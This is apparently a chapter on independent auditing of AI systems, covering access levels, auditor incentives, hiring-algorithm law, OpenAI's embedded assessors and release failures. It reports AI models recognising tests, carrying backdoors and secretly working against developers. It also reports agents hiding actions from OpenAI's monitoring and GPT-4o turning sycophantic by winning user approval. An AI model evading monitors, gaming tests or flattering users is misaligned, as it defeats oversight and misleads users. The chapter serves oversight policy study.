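Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. All three of the original companies had reduced their errors, most of all for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos did worse on that group than any of the three. This suggests that public criticism led the original companies to improve, but the evidence is not conclusive. The first audit had not tested Amazon and Kairos, so it is unknown whether they had improved too. The original three could also have tuned their services to the test photographs, which anyone could download.

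Queries worked well here partly because each photograph had an agreed label and the services could give only two answers. The refund agent can give any number of replies, many of them debatable, and no query would have revealed the manager's waiver.

### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries can't examine a modern AI system rigorously. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Query-only methods have often missed backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and other unusual inputs that cause failures.

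With queries alone, she also can't test the parts of a system separately. If the refund agent turns down a hostile request, she can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the message, so she doesn't know what would happen if the filter failed. A developer who knows her questions can also train the model to answer them well without correcting the underlying fault.

AI companies have argued against wider access. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. The manager's waiver is a simple counterexample, although it was in a log rather than in the code.

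*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a stronger case for queries, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because queries provide evidence about the actual system. They also work on any type of model, expose few secrets and let the auditor test situations that have not yet occurred. But the paper goes too far in guaranteeing that the results will match the system's behaviour in practice. Models can recognise tests, and Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes update a model during an evaluation or switch to a weaker one when their servers are busy.

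The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an auditor needs more than queries, and Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful. The access an auditor needs depends on what she wants to establish. She can use queries alone to compare error rates between groups. To claim that attackers are unlikely to find a message that defeats the agent, she should at least try the strongest attacks, which require white-box access. Even then she can't rule such a message out, because nobody can yet read a large model's rules from its numbers. To find out whether managers respect failed tests, she needs access to documents and staff.

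Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access. A few had seen models' written reasoning or some internal documents, mostly in work with the British and American governments' testing institutes. Access to models' internals was very rare.

### Security and secrecy

Developers have serious reasons to limit auditors' access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without its safeguards. Internal documents contain trade secrets, and privacy and export laws restrict who may see some of the data. An auditor who works for several rivals might reveal to one what she learned from another, even by accident.

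Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. A developer can give the auditor what they call de facto white-box access, through an interface that lets her run any calculation on the model but not copy it. She can also work in a secure room at the company, under a contract that makes her liable for leaks. METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises in this way after the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues add that a company can divide sensitive material among several auditors, so that none sees everything. They also point to company mergers, where special teams examine a competitor's secrets but take no part in decisions that could exploit them.

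These replies are convincing for documents and interviews, because financial auditors have handled confidential records for generations. There is less evidence that they hold for the internals of the largest models. Anthropic and AISI have tried a system that protects the secrets of both the developer and the tester during an evaluation, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. An interface that prevents copying must also be secure itself, and events in the summer of 2026 gave developers reason to doubt the security of such boundaries.

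The auditor also has to keep her test questions secret. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view or keep the questions without her consent. She can also include unusual marker text in them, which may later reveal that a model was trained on them. In fields such as biology, the questions and answers may be dangerous to publish.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusion. A high level does not mean that the company is safe, since an auditor can be highly confident that its safeguards are bad.

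| Level | Typical length | What the auditor still takes on trust | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells her | Already, with a few early examples |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | That her samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving her | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
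| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

In the case of the waived test, an auditor at AAL-1 would test the agent, read the checklist and probably believe the tick beside "safety tests complete". At AAL-2, she would compare a sample of checklists with the logs and interview staff, and would have a good chance of finding the waiver. If the manager had deleted the log entry and persuaded the engineer to keep quiet, the auditor would probably need the permanent monitoring of AAL-3. AAL-4 is for cases where the company might tamper with the monitoring itself, so several independent teams would make unannounced inspections and check the computer hardware.

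Financial auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, so an audit at the lower levels may not reveal it. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of highly capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

In early 2026, the best practice reached AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models among the first audits at that level. Many assessments are much shorter. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, was promised five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four, and had to narrow its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

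Auditors' access may be improving faster than the time they are given for testing. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Embedding auditors like this is one of the simpler ways to provide the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 and AAL-4 require. But an audit's level also depends on the auditors' independence and on what they examine, so the announcement is not enough to determine the level.

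The top two levels were out of reach mainly because an auditor would have to show that she had seen everything important. A company could train a model in secret, or an employee could carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. One possible check for secret training is to account for all of the company's computing power. If the records account for 97 per cent of its data centres' capacity, any hidden training there can have used only the other 3 per cent. Developers can't yet do this reliably for large systems.

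The auditor also needs proof that doesn't reveal the company's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about private data without showing the data, but it still requires too much computation for practical use with large models. Finally, someone can switch off a safeguard in seconds, so an auditor at these levels needs to detect changes almost as soon as they happen.

The four levels are a proposal, and Brundage and colleagues present the dates for the top two as uncertain. They have no data on how many more faults auditors would find at each higher level. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain work if developers adopted the scheme. The column on trust is still useful without the rest, because a reader of any audit report can ask what the auditor accepted without checking.

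### When a conclusion lapses

An audit's conclusion applies to the system the auditor examined, and parts of one report can go out of date at different speeds. If the supplier changes the model, the shop's test results no longer describe the current agent. The finding that managers waive failed tests remains relevant, because the same managers still make the decisions.

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the checks to these speeds. An auditor might examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and review specific decisions again after a major release or an incident. For behaviour that can change from day to day, they recommend automatic monitoring. Each conclusion would depend on conditions, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards, and would lapse when one of them was no longer met. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation must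 apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

Deciding which changes matter is difficult. A higher refund limit should invalidate the shop's audit, but a new greeting should not. A minor update from the supplier is harder to judge, and there is no agreed threshold for when a change to an AI system invalidates its audit. The shop could rerun its 1,000 test cases after each update. But if the failure rate rose from one in 10,000 messages to one in 1,000, the agent would still have more than a one-in-three chance of passing all of them.

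The auditor may not know when a supplier has changed the system. Researchers are developing tools that recognise a model by a "fingerprint" in its replies, and these may reveal when the supplier has replaced it. Brundage and colleagues found little research on whether anyone can reliably detect other changes from outside, such as new standing instructions or a different filter. The auditor has to rely on the supplier to disclose these changes.

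## Who chooses, pays and binds the auditor

The auditor who found the waived safety test refused to leave it out of her report, although the shop was paying her and could hire somebody else next year. Another auditor might have agreed. Suppose the shop pays £20,000 a year and she hopes to keep it as a client for five more years, so she has £100,000 of work to lose. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the shop will drop her over a bad report, honesty costs her £50,000 on average. If she omits the waiver, there may be a 2 per cent chance that someone finds out, which would cost her £500,000 in lost clients and damages, or £10,000 on average. Leniency pays whenever

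(chance of losing the client) × (value of future work) > (chance of exposure) × (cost of exposure).

Few auditors make this calculation, and many would report the waiver anyway. But *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing in which such incentives systematically pushed findings towards what managers wanted. Its worst-case example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud.

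An auditor can depend on a company that doesn't pay her. She may own shares in it, perhaps from an earlier job there, hope to work for it later, or need its permission to audit it again. A company that chooses its auditors, approves their staff and decides what they can see has power over them even if someone else pays.

### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing who chooses and pays auditors makes them more honest comes from pollution audits of factories. The regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the regulator and 473 of these plants.

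The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system, while the others kept the old one. Under the new system, plants were randomly assigned an auditor instead of choosing one. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

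Each change alters a term in the inequality above. A plant that can't choose its auditor can't punish her for an unfavourable report, so the left side falls almost to zero. The repeat visits raise the chance of exposure. If engineers re-check one audit in five at random, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one re-checked.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

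An independent survey at the end of the experiment found that plants under the new system also polluted less. Their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower, a modest drop compared with the normal spread between plants, and most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. The separate survey was essential because more honest audits alone would have made pollution appear to rise.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, re-checks and the bonus for accuracy together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from each. A government that copies only the central payment may see a much smaller effect.

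### From chimneys to AI companies

The Gujarat results apply to AI most directly where an auditor measures something that someone else can re-measure. If the shop's auditor reports that the refund agent made false promises in 4 of 300 test conversations, a second team can rerun the same version on the same conversations and grade the replies. The two counts will differ a little because the model's outputs vary, but a large gap would need an explanation. A judgement that managers take failed tests seriously is much harder to re-check, because a second interviewer may hear different accounts.

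Random assignment requires many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had enough of them, and the work there was standard. Few organisations can examine the most capable AI models, and they specialise in different things. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). A draw among five organisations would often pick one that lacked the right skills or had a recent contract with the company being audited.

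The audits were also compulsory, and a regulator that could punish the plants read the reports. This probably explains why the dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most, since they had the most to fear from an honest report. An AI company that invites an auditor voluntarily can end the arrangement, and there may be no authority to act on the findings. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that auditors can become useless when the client chooses and pays them, and that better rules can fix this in a compulsory system, but it is weaker evidence of what the same rules would do in a voluntary one.

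### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

A legal duty doesn't guarantee audits either. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results online. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in its seller or the employer. But the employer or the seller chooses and pays the auditor.

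The audit centres on a ratio for each group of applicants by sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer who posts a ratio of 0.4 has complied. This "audit" is closer to an evaluation because it has no criterion for an acceptable result.

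For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found bias audits from 18 employers, less than 5 per cent, and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if a tool largely replaces human judgement or greatly assists it. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit uses no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this null compliance.

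Employers have an incentive not to publish bad audit results. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, although every day of use can count as a separate violation. An employer might rather risk the fine than publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination lawsuit.

In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department relied on complaints and had received only two. An applicant rarely knows that software has rejected her, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most breaches. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's helpline, about three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right place. The department had also checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance,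 but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same 32.

### OpenAI's four assessors

The leading AI companies were under no comparable duty when they made their arrangements in late 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that they would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are with three organisations that test AI models and with Goodfire, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour.

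| Assessor | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success | The assessment covers a single training run |
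| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The auditors get considerable access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with the engineers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December. Transluce's staff can read models' written reasoning and many records from past training and tests. A longer assessment should follow in early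 2027.

The assessors still have much less access than an employee, and Transluce rejects the comparison. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

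If the shop's manager had chosen whom the auditor interviewed, he could, without lying, have left out the engineer who remembered the unrecorded waivers.

An audit's scope matters as much as the auditor's access. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A waiver like the one at the shop could therefore go undetected by all four. The planned second assessment by Transluce comes closest to filling this gap, because it is to cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

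METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. Apollo apparently ran into a similar problem. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". This is a short article from a minor news site, and Apollo's own reports will be better evidence.

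Unlike the others, Goodfire is closer to a contractor than to a third-party auditor, because its main readers are OpenAI's researchers and it helps them debug their training. Thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as an independent check on the company.

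### Who may cut the report

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Apollo accepted similar terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because it would look bad.

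These promises are hard to enforce from outside. A log of a manager waiving a failed test is both embarrassing and confidential, so the company can remove it to avoid embarrassment and truthfully cite confidentiality. Readers would then see a conclusion without the evidence for it.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Under the same terms, the shop engineer's memory of the two other waivers would have stayed out of the report because nothing in writing supported it, and the reader would have learned only that the shop had declined to confirm a statement.

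The ban on publishing results about internal models has a larger effect, because Transluce can't tell the public if it discovers that OpenAI's tests miss serious deception in a model used only by employees. Internal use can be dangerous too. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions. The committee's directors can act on the report, but they belong to the organisation under examination.

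The new terms improve on an earlier agreement, under which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own. Under the new terms, Apollo and Transluce can at least explain when restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list every access request that OpenAI approved or declined.

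A developer can also control an audit by delaying publication of its findings. The principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about management, which nobody can exploit and which customers may want to know about before they buy.

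Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has the final say on too much for the assessment to be called independent. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The criticism applies to the choice of staff, scope and evidence, which OpenAI largely controls, but less to the conclusions, since Transluce and Apollo write their own and can report how OpenAI limited them.

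### Who pays

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR also took no payment for its part in the Hugging Face investigation. It depends on donors, and CNBC reports that in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. With that much money from donors, METR could lose OpenAI's goodwill without getting into financial trouble. It still needs OpenAI to give it free use of the models and invite it back, because nobody else can give it access to OpenAI's systems.

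Anthropic has a more conventional arrangement and pays Accenture directly for evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic cited urgency as its reason, noted that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. CNBC also reports that Anthropic was talking to METR and other non-profits that planned to try parts of the same arrangement with their own funding.

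Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has solved the problem. Anthropic promises broader access but pays its evaluators, while OpenAI's unpaid assessors work within narrower limits. Accenture's size doesn't guarantee its independence, since Arthur Andersen was a large firm too. A single fee can't matter much to Accenture, but the other business it could win or lose with the same client may matter more.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

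Auditors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated the company's policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to working with outside assessors.

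According to thezvi, all three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week, and asking colleagues why they had to after Altman's public promise.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. They could both be partly true, since an employee who gives an evaluator a document without permission has broken a confidentiality rule but may also have helped the evaluation. Either way, an engineer at OpenAI who knows of an ignored warning now has reason to worry about telling an assessor, especially if she isn't on the approved list. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. Employees who speak to assessors would need similar protection.

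### What the rules require

Few rules yet require an outsider to examine an AI system, and most leave the choice of examiner to the company.

| Rule | Who must have a check | Who does it | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use hiring algorithms | An independent auditor whom the employer or seller picks | Within the year before use | Up to $500, then up to $1,500 per violation |
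| EU code of practice | Signatories that make the most capable general-purpose models | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Before release | None in the code; fines under the AI Act of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Makers of systems for hiring, credit and other sensitive uses | Usually the maker itself | Before sale, from December 2027 | Fines up to the same limits |

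The code of practice is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Under the code, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it rewards a company for making evaluators an unattractive offer, such as a few days of access on strict terms.

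The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. For most uses on the list, including hiring, the maker checks its own system against the requirements and declares that it complies. An accredited body must assess some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside approval. A hiring tool may therefore need an independent audit in New York but not in Paris, although the European requirements cover far more than a bias ratio and carry substantial fines.

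In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether an AI system meets safety criteria. In the original proposal by the non-profit Fathom, the government would license these bodies. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, which makes them easier to identify and discipline, but nobody has to hire them unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July, would bring verification organisations into federal law.

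For now, the only national arrangement in the United States is a one-page accord President Trump presented to technology companies at the White House in late September. It encourages them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI said its November agreements support its commitments under it, but it left OpenAI free to choose the assessors, the questions and the terms.

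### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

A weak audit may do harm if people trust it too much. Customers may buy a system they would otherwise have tested themselves, and lawmakers may decide they don't need to act. In Gujarat, the old audit reports showed almost every plant obeying the limit for particulates when most broke it, so a regulator would have done better to ignore the reports than to believe them.

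A rough calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose that half of all AI companies are safe, and that a lenient auditor gives a clean report to 95 per cent of the safe ones and 80 per cent of the unsafe ones. The chance that a company with a clean report is safe is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 per cent,

hardly better than the 50 per cent before the audit. A reader who believes that the auditor would clear only 10 per cent of unsafe companies will put the chance at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90 per cent. The damage comes from the gap between 54 and 90.

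The same auditor's bad reports are more useful. She gives them to 20 per cent of the unsafe companies and 5 per cent of the safe ones, so a company with a bad report has an 80 per cent chance of being unsafe. This supports the reply that imperfect scrutiny is better than none. METR and Redwood had limited time and freedom to publish, and they worked beside OpenAI's staff, but they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in its live safeguards. The evaluators haven't verified the fixes, but without their work the company might not have known what to fix.

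Both arguments are right, but for different readers. The company's engineers benefit from any fault that an outsider finds, however narrow the assessment. The public mostly sees a headline that independent experts have examined the models, and a clean result may tell it very little. Apollo and Transluce's right to publish the restrictions placed on them therefore matters, because it lets readers judge how much a clean report is worth, but only if journalists, customers and officials read about those restrictions. Lawmakers can also limit the harm from uninformative results by not accepting a voluntary assessment in place of a legal duty.

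### Pooled money, accreditation and an overseer

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit, rather than the company being assessed, to choose the assessors and pay them from a common fund that it would run. Each leading AI company would contribute, for instance, 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, this comes to about $10 million to $50 million each, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. Assessors would also have to stop assessing a company after a set period.

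This would apply two of Gujarat's changes to AI, because assessors would be paid centrally and companies would no longer choose them. An assessor who criticises OpenAI would no longer risk losing a fee from OpenAI. But she might still worry about annoying the whole industry, because the companies could jointly cut their contributions. This risk is more serious under Koivula and Tlaie's suggestion that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, provide the initial funding. A compulsory levy or government funding would remove the risk, although a government can also put pressure on an auditor.

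Accreditation would set a minimum standard for who may call themselves an auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades, with extra endorsements for specialities such as biology or security. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from choosing the auditor who asks for the least. OpenAI's pilot has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but its four assessors work under different terms.

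Gujarat's engineers also repeated the auditors' measurements, a check that a fund or a register doesn't provide. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that the United States created after Enron's collapse to inspect the auditors of public companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It might pick the shop's audit report at random, reread some of the 40 release records and ask why the auditor had accepted the corrected count of four false promises.

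New York's experience suggests that the overseer should choose its own cases instead of waiting for complaints. It would also need to see the same confidential records as the auditor, so companies would have to trust one more outsider with them. It would have to decide how strict to be while the profession is small. If it withdrew accreditation from two of the few organisations that can examine the most capable models, developers in Europe could more easily claim that no qualified evaluator was available.

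## Failures caught before release and failures missed

An overseer could establish whether auditors did their work properly, but not whether the work prevented any harm. The same doubt applies to unit tests and sandboxes. If a shop's engineers find a stray password in the order notes during a sandbox trial of an agent and remove it from the real notes, the shop loses no money. But it would also have lost none if the password had stayed there and the agent had never looked at the notes, so the shop can't tell from its accounts whether the fix prevented a loss.

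Companies also choose which caught and missed failures to publish. News that a test stopped a release can make a company look careful or its products look dangerous, so the published cases are unrepresentative. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI has disclosed only a minority of its losses of control during testing. Outside evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what their reports include. Developers often publish a system card, a report on a new model's tests and safeguards, but NPR found that the cards can give little detail on how the company reached its results.

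Incident databases have a different gap, since they can miss failures that companies catch before release. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on press coverage. One entry, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), covers the launch of a model that had not yet caused any reported harm. If a company quietly cancels a release after a bad test, there is no article and so no entry.

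Incident databases also don't count the systems that ran without trouble, so they can't show how often systems fail. Suppose one lists 30 harmful incidents with audited systems and 10 with unaudited ones. If there are 3,000 audited systems and 100 unaudited ones, the audited systems have a lower incident rate, 1 per cent against 10 per cent, despite having three times as many incidents. Even these rates could mislead, because companies may audit their riskiest systems first, and an audited company may notice failures that another would overlook.

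### What a good study would compare

A good study would take several hundred similar systems, such as shops' refund agents, and give a randomly chosen half an extra check, such as an outside audit. The others would keep their usual checks. The researchers would record every failure the extra check found and what the companies did about it. After release, people who didn't know which systems had received the extra check would monitor all of them in the same way and count the harmful failures per million uses.

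The study would have to be large. Suppose that 10 per cent of systems cause serious harm in their first year and that audits halve this. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, the researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

systems in each group. (The normal distribution supplies 1.96 for the 5 per cent and 0.84 for the 80.) There are enough online shops for this, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

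Researchers could run a cheaper study, based on the same idea as the mutation score, by planting known faults in a system and counting how many each check detects. The faults might include training chats with the old 60-day policy or a payment service that responds late. This would give a miss rate for each check, but only for the kinds of fault the researchers thought to plant.

Without such studies, most of the evidence comes from individual cases. They can show how checks succeed or fail, but not how often.

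### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had realised something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

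OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. The company ran sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of people using the old version.

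The new version did well on the test questions, and users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' concerns and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

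The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. The shop would make the same mistake if it trained its agent on customers' satisfaction scores and then tested it with a satisfaction survey, since customers who got refunds against the policy would rate it highly.

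OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. The company suspects that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over doubts about behaviour, even when the A/B test results are good.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers than usual because of faults in the software and settings that ran the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in time.

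| Bug | Began | Effect | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | Fix on 4 September |
| Engineers put a wrong setting on one type of server | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| New code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler | 25–26 August | The most probable token sometimes vanished from the choices | Reversed on 4 September for the first affected model |

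Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and measures performance. Its engineers also make spot checks and send each change to a small "canary" group before releasing it to everyone. These checks missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the test task.

The first bug initially affected only 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Suppose the model handles 90 per cent of requests well, and only 60 per cent of those that go to the wrong server. The overall rate then falls by 0.8 per cent of 30 points, or 0.24 percentage points. To distinguish a drop of d from chance at a pass rate of p, a tester needs roughly 8p(1 − p)/d² cases for each version, which here means

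8 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0024² = 125,000.

On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the bug much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests. On the same assumptions, the drop would then have been 4.8 points, and about 310 cases would have been enough to detect it. But a tester would have had to send those cases through the live service, because a separate test server might not have had the fault. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

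The third bug appeared after engineers removed a workaround. They had added it in December 2024 because the most probable token occasionally disappeared, and they removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. Like the averaging bug in Keras, this fault depended on the batch size, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

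Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its privacy rules, which protect customers, also made the bugs harder to find because they limited which conversations engineers could read.

### The Epic sepsis model

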